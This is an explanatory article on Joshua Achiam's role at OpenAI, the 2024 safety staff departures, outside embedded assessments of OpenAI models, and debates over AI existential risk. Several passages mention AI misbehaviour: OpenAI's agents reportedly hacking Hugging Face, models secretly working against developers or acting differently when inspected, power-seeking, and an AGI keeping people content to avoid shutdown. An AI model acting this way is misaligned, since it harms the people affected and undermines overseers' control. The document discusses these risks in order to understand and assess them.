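# Joshua Achiam as OpenAI's Head of Mission Alignment, 2024 to 2026

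## Why safety staff left OpenAI in 2024

Joshua Achiam is an AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI. On 25 September 2024, chief executive Sam Altman named him Head of Mission Alignment, a new post meant to keep the company's conduct and culture in line with its mission. OpenAI had disbanded his team by February 2026, and Achiam announced in July 2026 that he was leaving.

Many of OpenAI's safety staff left in the months before Achiam's appointment. Several said publicly that they no longer trusted the company with the technology it was building, while others gave different reasons or none.

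### OpenAI's mission and the people who worried about it

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The company defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work," a definition that former employee Saunders (2024) quoted to the U.S. Senate in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*.

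Systems like that might not do what people want. Alignment is the technical work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. ("Mission alignment" borrows the word but concerns the company's behavior, not the AI's.) Researchers who think alignment could fail very badly talk about existential risk, or x-risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Fortune (2023) reported that Altman signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 putting the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

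The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, nonprofits and writers who work on severe risks from AI. Much of its staff and money comes from effective altruism (EA), an overlapping movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Many AI researchers did not share the community's fears. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, named Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun among those who thought the threat was overhyped and AGI was still decades away. Anyone who agreed with them had less reason to be concerned about the departures.

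### The Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to steer AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. They set out the problem in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). Developers at the time aligned their models largely through human feedback. People judged a model's answers, and training pushed the model towards the answers they preferred. This method depends on people telling good answers from bad ones, which they could not reliably do for a system much smarter than themselves.

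The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one. It would test its methods, partly by training misaligned models on purpose and checking that the methods caught them. It would then use vast amounts of computing power ("compute") to scale up the automated researcher's work, so the plan depended on compute. Sutskever and Leike gave themselves four years, and OpenAI publicly promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years."

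Four months later the nonprofit's board fired Altman. According to Lawfare, the directors did not trust him to share safety-relevant information candidly. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the firing but said he regretted it when the staff rebelled. Altman returned within five days, and the safety-focused directors lost their seats.

### Who left, and the reasons they gave

William Saunders left OpenAI early in 2024 after three years there. Benzinga's *Former OpenAI Staffer Who Resigned Over Safety Issues* reports that he worked on the Superalignment team and objected to the company putting products before safety. At the Senate hearing that September, according to TechTarget, he said he had "lost faith that by themselves they would make responsible decisions about AGI."

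Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had joined in 2022, quit in April. According to VentureBeat, he had expected OpenAI to put more into safety research as its systems grew more capable, and left when it did not. Cullen O'Keefe, from the same governance team, also resigned. OpenAI reportedly fired Leopold Aschenbrenner of the Superalignment team for leaking information (Fortune, 2024).

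Sutskever announced his exit on 14 May. Leike followed almost at once, with a post that read "I resigned."

The two men explained their departures very differently. Sutskever wrote that he was sure OpenAI's AGI would be "both safe and beneficial," then founded Safe Superintelligence. He later testified that he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better, CTech reported. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever also testified to weighing concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year before the 2023 firing, but he did not give those concerns as his reason for leaving.

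In a series of posts on 17 May, Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's core priorities, and that they had finally reached a breaking point. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes his best-known line, that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members of the Superalignment team that it was breaking up the team and moving them elsewhere in the company. Leike soon joined Anthropic, a rival AI developer.

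John Schulman, another cofounder, took over Leike's role, according to The Decoder. By August, Schulman had gone to Anthropic too. His case does not fit the pattern well, because he said on X that he wanted to return to hands-on alignment work and denied that a lack of support for it at OpenAI was why he left.

### How many left

The usual figure, that about half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left by August 2024, comes from one former insider, Kokotajlo. He told Goldman that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and that about 16 remained. He did not publish a list.

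Kokotajlo's estimate looks about right when checked against the names in the press. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months*, which drew on reporting by Vox, listed Sutskever, Leike, O'Keefe, Kokotajlo, Saunders, Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. Goldman added Schulman, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Todor Markov, Jonathan Uesato and Jeffrey Wu. That makes fifteen, close to the fourteen or so that Kokotajlo's numbers imply, though the two groups may not match person for person.

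Kokotajlo counted only people who worked on the dangers of future, much more powerful systems. OpenAI had other staff working on the safety of its existing models, and some former Superalignment researchers continued similar projects on other teams. By October, Fortune (2024) was referring more broadly to half the "safety-focused staff." Kokotajlo also said he could not speak to everyone's reasons, but he described "people sort of individually giving up" rather than a coordinated walkout.

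### What the leavers complained about

The best evidence on the Superalignment team's compute is Kahn (2024), *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, which is based on half a dozen anonymous sources. All of them said the team never got anything close to 20%. Its share in the quarterly budget was much smaller, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budgets. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, was among those involved in the decisions. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

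OpenAI's pledge was vague enough to leave it some defense. One source told Kahn that nobody had ever explained whether it meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or a percent or two at first with most of it in year four. OpenAI had also pledged the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment and said it expected many teams to contribute, so the Superalignment team was not promised all of it. Still, the pledge is hard to reconcile with OpenAI turning down the main team's requests and then closing the team within a year. Kahn's sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five said access got worse after the failed attempt to remove Altman, while one said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. If that source is right, the shortage was not simply a punishment for Sutskever's vote.

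Leike complained that OpenAI as a company put products before safety, and there is some support for this beyond his own team. Fortune's sources said staff had nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o, the model OpenAI released in May 2024. A U.S. Senate (2024) letter to Altman quotes another former employee, who called the safety work "rushed and not very solid." Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike by arguing for rigorous testing of the models then in development, with less weight on theories about how to control future ones. Part of the dispute was therefore about method, but nine days of testing would be a problem on either view if the work needed longer.

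**Exit terms tied to equity.** In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed violated it, Piper reported, and anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity (shares they had already earned), likely worth millions of dollars. Kokotajlo refused to sign and said the equity he was giving up was at least 85% of his family's net worth.

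Altman apologized in a post, reprinted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then obtained documents signed by Altman and other executives, which Gizmodo pointed out were hard to reconcile with that account. Fortune (2025) reported that Markov, by then an Anthropic employee, went further in a 2025 court declaration, calling Altman "a person of low integrity who had directly lied to employees" about his part in the practice. Altman's signature does not prove that he had read the clause, but the episode badly damaged trust among staff who were already unsure of him.

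**Staff had no safe way to raise concerns.** Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal activity, and no law yet covered many of the risks that worried these researchers. An employee who thought a model was dangerous could tell the company but had little protection for telling anyone else.

Safety staff lost trust in OpenAI's leaders, and this contributed to their other reasons for leaving. Kokotajlo told Vox that he had "gradually lost trust" in the leaders and no longer believed they could handle AGI responsibly. He told Goldman that the removal of the safety-focused directors "sort of sealed the deal." He also described a chilling effect on research into AGI risks, with communications and lobbying staff gaining more say over what researchers could publish. In August 2024, he and Saunders wrote to the sponsor of SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful models,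 that OpenAI's objections to the bill did "not seem in good faith."

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI, including Kokotajlo and Saunders. All four who still worked there signed anonymously. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the most eminent researchers in AI, endorsed the letter. Its argument was that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems that outsiders don't, and have financial reasons to keep it to themselves. Until governments oversee them properly, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. The signatories asked companies to commit to four things:

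1. No agreements that bar criticism of the company over risks, and no retaliation for such criticism through vested pay or shares.
2. A verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organization.
3. A culture of open criticism, in which staff may also raise concerns with the public so long as they protect trade secrets.
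4. No retaliation against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth was the most demanding, but the signatories qualified it by accepting that people should avoid releasing confidential material unnecessarily, and should try an adequate anonymous process first once one existed.

### What OpenAI had already done

OpenAI moved fastest on the exit terms. It told the senators that it had voided the non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees, and that it had informed staff in May and again in July. This met much of the first demand, but in July a group of whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the U.S. markets regulator, to act over the old agreements.

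Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* reported that a company spokesperson pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" as a reporting channel. OpenAI had introduced the hotline in March, before the letter. The signatories wanted more than a company hotline, since they had also asked for a way to report to regulators and an independent body.

The largest change was a new board committee, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which OpenAI (2024) announced on 28 May, eleven days after Leike's posts. Bret Taylor chaired it, and fellow directors Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman led it with him. Five of the company's technical and policy experts, including Schulman, were also members. The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safeguards, and could only make recommendations to the full board. Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, saw a problem with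 the chief executive helping to run the review, because Leike had just accused the leadership of neglecting safety.

On 16 September 2024, OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the SSC would become an independent oversight committee of the board. Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair, with D'Angelo, Seligman and the retired general Paul Nakasone as members. Together with the full board, the committee could now delay a model's release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns. Altman was no longer a member, and Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*, interpreted this change as a response to concerns about conflicts of interest.

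This was a serious response to the complaint about rushed launches, at least on paper, but it did not restore the Superalignment team or its compute.

### The resignations of 25 September

Nine days later Murati resigned after six and a half years at the company. McGrew, by then chief research officer, and Barret Zoph, a vice president of research, left the same day. Murati said she wanted time and space for her "own exploration," according to Axios' *CTO Mira Murati leaves OpenAI as other execs depart*, and Altman said the three had decided to leave independently and amicably. *Mira Murati's exit sets the stage for OpenAI's reinvention* (Meyer and Goldman, 2024) connected the departures to OpenAI's plans for a new structure in which the nonprofit's board would no longer control the business.

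None of the three led a safety team, and none gave safety as a reason for leaving. Murati had often settled arguments between safety researchers and the commercial side, so her exit mattered to both. But according to Kahn, she and McGrew had also been part of the management that refused to give the Superalignment team its compute. Altman gave Achiam the new post when announcing these three departures, not those of the safety researchers.

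## What the post was for and what the team did

Altman defined Achiam's post in one sentence of his note to staff on 25 September 2024, which Neowin's *OpenAI leadership shakeup* reprints in full. Achiam would work across the company to get "all pieces (and culture) right" so that OpenAI could succeed at its mission. Altman did not explain what the pieces were or what Achiam could do if one was wrong. He also did not mention the safety researchers who had left or the technical work of alignment.

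Most of the note was about Murati, McGrew and Zoph and their successors. But Altman also gave Achiam a senior position, reporting directly to him alongside five others who led research, products and security. Altman said he had spent most of the past year on the non-technical side of OpenAI and now wanted to concentrate on technology and products. That left room for someone else to look after the company's culture, though Altman did not say this was why he had created the post.

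### Achiam's earlier work

Achiam came to the post from technical research. He earned a PhD at UC Berkeley, where he studied reinforcement learning, a way of training AI systems by trial and error. He joined OpenAI as an intern in mid-2017 and stayed on as a research scientist, working mainly on safety. He also worked on Spinning Up in Deep RL, OpenAI's teaching materials for people new to reinforcement learning.

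His interests then moved away from the technical side, as he explained in a talk recorded in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026). He had come to think that some safety questions have no purely technical answer, because society has to negotiate how much risk is acceptable. In his view, people first have to discuss which outcomes they could live with, and developers can then turn the answers into specifications and build systems that meet them. This helps explain why a safety researcher ended up running a team that spent so much of its time talking to people outside AI.

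### How OpenAI described the job

A year after Achiam took the post, OpenAI was describing it rather differently. His biography in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025), the record of an online forum that October, describes him as helping the company with "defining and evangelizing the mission." Evangelizing the mission means promoting it, whereas Altman's sentence could have covered telling executives that they were getting something wrong. "Defining" is potentially a stronger word, since whoever defines a mission has some say over what would count as betraying it.

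When the team closed, OpenAI called it "a support function to help employees and the public understand our mission," according to Data Phoenix. This description deserves some caution, because OpenAI had a reason to make a team it was closing sound minor. But the description fits the 2025 biography, which OpenAI wrote before the closure. Either the job narrowed over time or Altman's sentence overstated it from the start.

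Some news coverage made the team sound much more technical than this. Panda (2026) wrote in *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’* that OpenAI formed the team to keep its models "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values." This is almost certainly a mix-up with OpenAI's Alignment team, which the company's job listing *Researcher, Alignment* describes as working to make AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values." OpenAI used the same wording in a listing for a research manager on that team.

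The Alignment team does experimental research, such as designing tests of whether models follow human intent and looking for ways to supervise systems that are hard for people to check. *Hello World*, the first post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, emphasizes AI capable of recursive self-improvement (helping to build better versions of itself). Achiam's team was not responsible for any of this work, so closing it did not in itself end the work. Panda's statement that OpenAI had disbanded a second "core safety-focused unit" is therefore misleading.

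### What the team did

The fullest account of the team's work comes from the October 2025 forum. The host, Natalie Cone of OpenAI, said Achiam's team led much of the work that forum members had joined. She mentioned its collaboration with philanthropists and a recent gathering of university faculty. Achiam described talks with large philanthropies about where AI could do the most good. He also thanked the nonprofit commission, which had advised OpenAI on the future of its charitable arm.

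Achiam was most specific about the 1,000 Nonprofit Jam, which OpenAI held in many U.S. cities to help charities use AI. Teachers there told him they used AI to prepare classroom materials. As far as he could remember, another participant was using it to research overfishing in a place where people depended on fishing for a living. He mostly said "we" when he talked about these projects, so it's hard to tell how much of the work was his team's and how much was the wider company's.

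In his February 2026 talk, Achiam gave a slightly different list of what he had focused on as Head of Mission Alignment. It again included philanthropy, but also the effects of AI on international security and new kinds of risk that current safety frameworks might miss. Work on those new risks would have been the closest to what had worried the departing researchers, but Achiam did not say what came of it.

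There is no public sign of a paper, policy or internal decision that came from the team. The nearest candidate is a paper on international security that Achiam wrote with several OpenAI colleagues. OpenAI publicized it in the newsletter that announced his next job, and credited it to the new role. He had probably started it in the old one, since he was already working on the subject. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, wrote in the newsletter that the paper mainly argues that experts' forecasts about AI differ so widely that the uncertainty is itself dangerous, because it makes governments more likely to miscalculate. This is advice for governments and has little to do with OpenAI's own conduct.

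The team may have had influence that left no record, for example if Achiam talked an executive out of a bad idea. But outsiders have no way to check, which is a real weakness in a post meant to keep a company honest about its mission.

### Explaining the restructuring

Achiam's most prominent public task was to explain OpenAI's new corporate structure. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, which must balance a social purpose against its investors' interests. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which kept control of the business and held a stake worth roughly $130 billion. The Foundation's first commitment was $25 billion for health and helping society adapt to AI.

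The restructuring was an obvious test for someone in charge of mission alignment. A year earlier, OpenAI had planned to end the nonprofit board's control of the business. At the forum, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that state regulators had given feedback on keeping the nonprofit in charge and making it independent enough. There is no public account of Achiam's team pressing for the same thing inside the company.

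Achiam argued in favor of the result. He said that the old structure had proved "creakier than any of us had anticipated," that the new one let the nonprofit start spending on good causes now instead of years later, and that everyone had received fair value in the transition. These may be good arguments, but he was advocating for a decision the company had already made, which is closer to the job described in his biography than to the one in Altman's note.

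### What powers the post had

Departing safety staff had complained about computing power, rushed releases and leaders they did not trust. Achiam's post gave him little formal authority over any of these.

OpenAI had publicly pledged compute to the Superalignment team, a pledge that Lawfare called "not a trivial commitment" for a company that spends so much on computing. OpenAI made no such pledge to Achiam's team, which would not have needed one for its own work. At the October 2025 forum, Achiam said that researchers routinely told him they were short of compute, and that the safety teams wished they could run more experiments.

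His remedy was for OpenAI to grow. He expected the new structure to make it easier to raise money and buy more compute, which would benefit the safety teams along with everyone else. He did not suggest giving the safety teams a larger share of the compute. Cone added that staff gave up a lot of computing time before a launch so that safety testing could come first. Both accounts could be true, since a company can prioritize testing its next product while longer-term safety research waits.

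Two other bodies had formal roles in deciding whether a model was safe to launch. Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* that OpenAI's Preparedness team evaluated models for catastrophic risks before public release. The board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a release.

Achiam did not claim any such authority for himself. He described the SSC as having the final say over releases and safety standards, and was most pleased that its members could consider only the mission in those decisions. Kwon explained that the committee belongs to the nonprofit, whose directors have a legal duty to further its mission, while the directors of a public benefit corporation have to weigh its mission against investors' interests. So the strongest formal protection for the mission was a committee that OpenAI had set up before it created Achiam's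 post.

Sutskever sat on the board for the first four months that he co-led the Superalignment team. Achiam reported to Altman, and neither Altman's note nor OpenAI's later descriptions of the job mentioned a separate reporting line to the directors. Reporting to the chief executive can be very useful because it gives regular access to the person who makes most of the decisions, but it is much less useful when the chief executive's own conduct is the problem, as several of the people who left believed it was.

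### The end of the team

In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had broken up the team in the preceding weeks and moved its seven employees to new roles. Other outlets put the number at six or seven. A spokesperson said the employees would do similar work but did not say what their new roles were. OpenAI attributed the change to the routine reorganizations of a fast-moving company.

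That explanation is plausible because the team was small and the restructuring it had helped to explain was complete. But even if its members continued similar work, OpenAI gave up having one group responsible for the mission across the whole company, with a leader who reported to Altman.

Achiam became OpenAI's Chief Futurist and said in *Introducing Our Chief Futurist* that he would study "how the world will change in response to AI, AGI, and beyond." He worked with Jason Pruet, a physicist who had spent his career in the U.S. national laboratories and in government. One of their main subjects was test-time compute, which means letting an AI system think for longer to get a better answer. Achiam thought this simple idea had surprising consequences for competition between companies and between countries. He and Pruet hoped to publish roughly every two weeks.

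Altman had originally asked Achiam to look at OpenAI itself. The new job mostly concerned the world outside the company, although Achiam said he still liked to take part in internal discussions and argue for the public interest. He called the role "novel and experimental." Five months later, he announced that he was leaving OpenAI.

### Who has done similar work since

The closest thing to a successor inside OpenAI is the Strategic Futures team, which the policy writer Dean Ball joined the company to lead in July 2026. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *That Untravell'd World* (2026), Ball said the team covers catastrophic risk, recursive self-improvement, the effects of AI on jobs, and relations between AI companies and governments. It works on proposals for legislation and on "internal governance within the lab." OpenAI published nothing that explicit about Achiam's team. Strategic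 Futures reports to Kwon, one level further from the top than Achiam was.

In August the team started a blog. Ball (2026) presented it in *Introducing Intelligence Age* as a place for its authors' own views, not OpenAI's positions. The team therefore had public output within weeks, while Achiam's team never seems to have had any. By then, however, Strategic Futures had lost the Preparedness team, one of the groups it had planned to work with. OpenAI dissolved Preparedness that month and gave its duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). In *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), Axios counted Achiam's exit among a "spate of departures" from safety and alignment that also included Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems.

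OpenAI has also begun to give outsiders access to the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams, Kara and colleagues, 2026) proposed that independent evaluators have much the same access to a developer's systems, staff and documents as an employee. Altman promised "employee-like access" in September 2026, after details emerged of how OpenAI's AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations that would take part in a pilot.

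- Apollo Research is looking at whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. It has a team of six for four months.
- METR is looking for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including any that the company's own tests missed.
- Transluce is checking how well OpenAI's alignment tests pick up behavior such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the length of its stay as six weeks.
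- Goodfire is studying the internal workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work.

Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot and approved of its partners, but argued that it fell short of Altman's promise. Other safety researchers agreed, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four partners seemed able to talk to employees and that none could see the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time. The pilot also provides less than Charnock and colleagues recommended,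 which was continuous assessment with a detailed report at least every quarter.

Even so, the assessors have an agreed way to tell the public what they find, which Achiam's team lacked. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unflattering. Apollo can publish what employees tell it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. These terms suit questions about how a model behaves, which outsiders can test themselves. They would suit Achiam's original brief much less well, because a company's culture is hard to judge without reading its messages or talking freely to its staff.

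## What Achiam said about the AI safety community

Most of Achiam's public comments on AI risk are posts on X from 2021 to early 2024, before his appointment. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, collected and responded to many of them in *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis* (2024), and Achiam checked a draft for major errors.

Mowshowitz began the compilation with an apology. A week earlier, he had called Achiam OpenAI's head of alignment, confusing a job about the company's conduct with one about its AI. He had also interpreted one post as a lecture to effective altruists that misalignment risk from AGI was not real, without looking for other posts that would have put it in context. He had tried and failed to reach Achiam for comment. After reading much more, he concluded that Achiam clearly did believe in the risk but dismissed the versions of it that worried many other people most.

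### How large the risk is

In November 2022, Achiam put the chance of everyone being dead within ten years at one in a million. For the next hundred years, he said only that the chance was "much less than 100%." He also wrote that anyone who put the chance of AGI "immediately and intentionally" killing everyone at 5 to 10% or more was "absolutely not thinking clearly."

The one-in-a-million figure covers death from any cause before a deadline, while the remark about 5 to 10% covers only a sudden, deliberate killing by an AGI, whenever someone builds one. A person could think such a killing 5% likely and still give a tiny probability for the next ten years, if they expected AGI to take much longer. So it would be wrong to say that the estimates of Achiam and the people he criticized differed by a factor of 50,000.

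Mowshowitz objected to the one-in-a-million figure because Achiam's whole picture of AI might be mistaken. Suppose Achiam was 99% sure of his picture and gave a 1% chance to a rival one, under which everyone has a 5% chance of being dead within the ten years. Even if the risk is zero under Achiam's own picture, the total is then 1% of 5%, or 0.05%, which is 500 times one in a million. To keep the total to one in a million, he would have to give the rival picture no more than a 1 in 50,000 chance.

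Achiam had a reason for confidence. In April 2023 he wrote that a hard takeoff, in which AI very quickly becomes far more capable than people, was "extremely unlikely and largely ruled out on physical grounds." But "largely ruled out" is a much weaker claim than one chance in 50,000. Mowshowitz accepted that the figure was less strange than it looked, because it covered only people being physically dead by 2032. It excluded scenarios in which people were still alive then but could no longer prevent a disaster.

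The remark about people not thinking clearly is harder to defend. His own low estimate was not enough to support it, because he also needed to show that nobody could reasonably reach 5% from the same evidence.

Achiam explained his optimism in an undated essay, *Two Opposing Views on AGI Safety*. On one view, the far future is like a chaotic system, in which small actions now could save or ruin everything. On the other, it is like a system in statistical mechanics, the physics of very large numbers of particles, in which individual jolts average out. On this second view, people will gradually develop many advanced AIs, the worst outcomes are improbable, and things will most likely be fine if enough scientists work on safety. Achiam described his own position as about 10% the first view and 90% the second, but warned that people could still get things "really wrong."

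Ten percent is a lot of weight to give a view on which mistakes made now could doom everyone. It is somewhat hard to reconcile with calling a 5% estimate unclear thinking, even though it doesn't amount to a 10% chance of extinction, since people might avoid those mistakes.

In June 2023 Achiam asked people to stop trading arguments for and against existential risk and to discuss how likely particular scenarios were. Mowshowitz thought this method was biased, because if people add up only the disasters they can describe, everything they fail to think of counts as a good outcome. He believed good outcomes would not happen by default and that people would have to engineer them. This is probably the main reason the two men disagreed so much about the size of the risk.

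Achiam listed dangers of his own. A helpful, well-aligned AGI might solve a scientific problem for people who then use the answer to build a superweapon. Humanity might gradually change into something that one person would call a catastrophe and another a utopia. He also worried that AI systems would run much of the world in ways nobody could explain, so that many things might fail together. David Krueger (2022), an AI researcher, replied that Achiam's thread made many good points that the x-risk field underappreciated, but said he had "several significant disagreements."

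### Posts against complacency

Achiam also criticized people who dismissed the danger. In a March 2024 post, he called total doomerism baseless but unconcerned optimism "jarring and indefensible," and thought the optimism was even worse when people relied on Yann LeCun's word for it. A year earlier, he had agreed with LeCun that a hard takeoff was very unlikely, but made fun of him for calling it impossible, comparing him to a disaster movie character who says the same shortly before the disaster. He added that existential risk was real, that AGI made several kinds of it more likely, and that people should definitely reduce it.

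Achiam also sometimes defended the safety community. Mowshowitz found a thread in which Achiam rejected the accusation that effective altruists had played down existential risk from AI while pretending to care about other causes. In another thread, from November 2022, Achiam shared papers and courses for people who wanted to learn about AI safety.

Achiam's best warning came on 28 April 2023, when he argued that an AI wouldn't have to take power by stealth or force, as many safety researchers feared, because companies wanted AI to handle more and more decisions with little human oversight. He said any strategy that relied on AI never getting power or resources was "dead on arrival." His warning has held up well, because companies have since given AI agents a lot of this work.

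Mowshowitz agreed with the warning but not with Achiam's proposal to work out safeguards field by field. Developers would need to stop an AI from making ruinous financial decisions, limit what it could spend on its own computing and retraining, and keep it from favoring one side in politics. Achiam thought general questions, such as how to detect power-seeking, were useless by comparison. But customers mostly want agents that can take on loosely defined tasks in any field, and it's hard to write a complete set of safeguards for such agents.

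Achiam also thought that humans and AI were unlikely to fight over resources because people were willing to hand things over: "There just isn't a competition." Mowshowitz has the stronger argument. If everyone tells an AI agent to make them money, the agents compete with one another, and people may lose control of the result even though they started the agents willingly.

### Ordinary engineering safety

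In March 2021 Achiam wrote that if AI developers adopted the safety practices common in other engineering fields, "we'll get there." These practices are well established in aerospace engineering, in which he has a degree. Engineers list the ways a system could fail, work out which failures matter most, add safeguards, and write up the analysis so others can check it. Achiam counted himself among "the x-risk people" but said most of them would reject his view of how to prevent existential catastrophe. He called their wholesale rejection of other fields' practices one of the dumbest mistakes a group of very smart people had ever made.

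Mowshowitz considered these practices necessary but nowhere near sufficient. Hazard analysis works best when engineers know roughly how a system can fail and can test it under realistic conditions. Unlike a bridge, a sufficiently capable AI might behave differently when it is being inspected. Still, Mowshowitz thought someone who believed strongly in standard practices would be very valuable at OpenAI, because some major AI companies did not follow even those.

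On this point, Achiam's views were closest to those of the people who left. Staff who complained that GPT-4o got only nine days of safety testing were asking for ordinary engineering care, and a person could agree with them without believing that extinction was likely.

His views on the use of computing power were less helpful to them. In August 2022 he wrote that there was "no clear distinction between alignment work and capabilities work yet." Capabilities work is research that makes AI more able. In March 2024, two months before OpenAI broke up the Superalignment team, he posted that this was "still true." If he was right, it is hard to say what a promise of compute for alignment covers. Mowshowitz agreed that most alignment work also makes AI more capable, but thought people could usually tell the two apart.

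### Whether AI would seek power

An instrumental goal is one an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal. Money, computing power and not being switched off would be useful for almost any large task, so a capable AI might pursue them whatever task its developers gave it. People who work on AI risk call this instrumental convergence, and much of the worry about an AI takeover depends on it. Carlsmith (2021) stated the standard version cautiously in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, writing that very intelligent agents with problematic objectives "would plausibly have instrumental incentives to seek power over humans."

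On 9 March 2023 Achiam argued that the safety community was assuming this without proof. A goal such as "bring me coffee" leaves an AI free to choose its methods. But every goal like that has a longer version that also specifies the method, such as "bring me coffee by walking to the machine, pressing the button and walking back." An AI with exactly that goal would have no use for money or power.

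If nearly all possible goals are harmless, an AI whose goal differs slightly from the intended one will almost certainly still have a harmless goal. In the extreme case, dangerous goals would have "measure zero," meaning they make up 0% of the total even though some exist, like the whole numbers among all the numbers on a line. If dangerous goals are common, a small error is much more likely to be serious. Achiam said that nobody knew which of these was true, and that people should investigate before making such large claims.

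Mowshowitz accepted the logic but found it absurd to think that so few of the goals people would actually give an AI were dangerous. Humans spend much of their lives pursuing things they want only as a means to something else. He also thought that AI models had already shown the same tendency in tests.

Another problem with counting goals is that training does not pick them evenly. Developers usually reward an AI for getting results because they don't want to spell out every step. This should favor AIs that choose their own methods, which are more likely to find power useful. Goals that make power useful could be a tiny share of all possible goals but a large share of those that training produces.

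But training might also favor harmless goals. Achiam expected that pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of human writing, would push AI towards human values. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to show mathematically when agents would tend to seek power, but it is still disputed whether theorems of this kind prove the premise the argument depends on.

Achiam's "we don't know" is reasonable, but it doesn't support a figure of one in a million, because nobody can be that confident that dangerous goals are rare without knowing how common they are. Confidence in so low a figure would need some other basis, such as an expectation that AGI is still far off.

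In November 2022 he gave another reason for thinking that AI would not kill people. An AGI trying to avoid shutdown, he wrote, could simply make humans so happy that they would want to keep it running. This is a fair point about killing, but people who depend on an AI that keeps them content to protect itself have arguably still lost control. Achiam seemed to expect something somewhat similar. In August 2023 he called *Her*, a 2013 film about a man who falls in love with an AI, the only AI movie that correctly predicts the future. He thought that alignment in the film works well enough to avoid doom, but that the AIs eventually want to go their own way. Mowshowitz thought that the film might be right about the humans but was a poor guide to the AIs, because their behavior had to suit the plot.

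### Human values

In July 2023 Achiam complained that many alignment researchers wanted AI to share human values but showed little interest in what those values were. He said that they often lived very unusual lives and rejected much of what other people cared about. Some of them answered that stopping AI from killing everyone was urgent and that culture could wait, which Achiam called the "ultimate cop out." He asked what they wanted to protect, such as the human body, today's political beliefs, or people's freedom to change these things. He also said that if they feared AI influence, they needed a theory of which kinds were legitimate. He added that he considered alignment research important and was not attacking it.

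Mowshowitz replied that Yudkowsky and others had been working on the problem of human values for well over a decade. They had concluded that any list of values written now would probably get something important wrong, because human values are so complicated and people disagree about them so much. One of their proposals, coherent extrapolated volition, is for an AI to work out what people would collectively want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Mowshowitz's priority was to keep people alive and in control so that they could make these choices later. He also argued that developers can learn how to give an AI any chosen set of values before anyone decides what those values should be.

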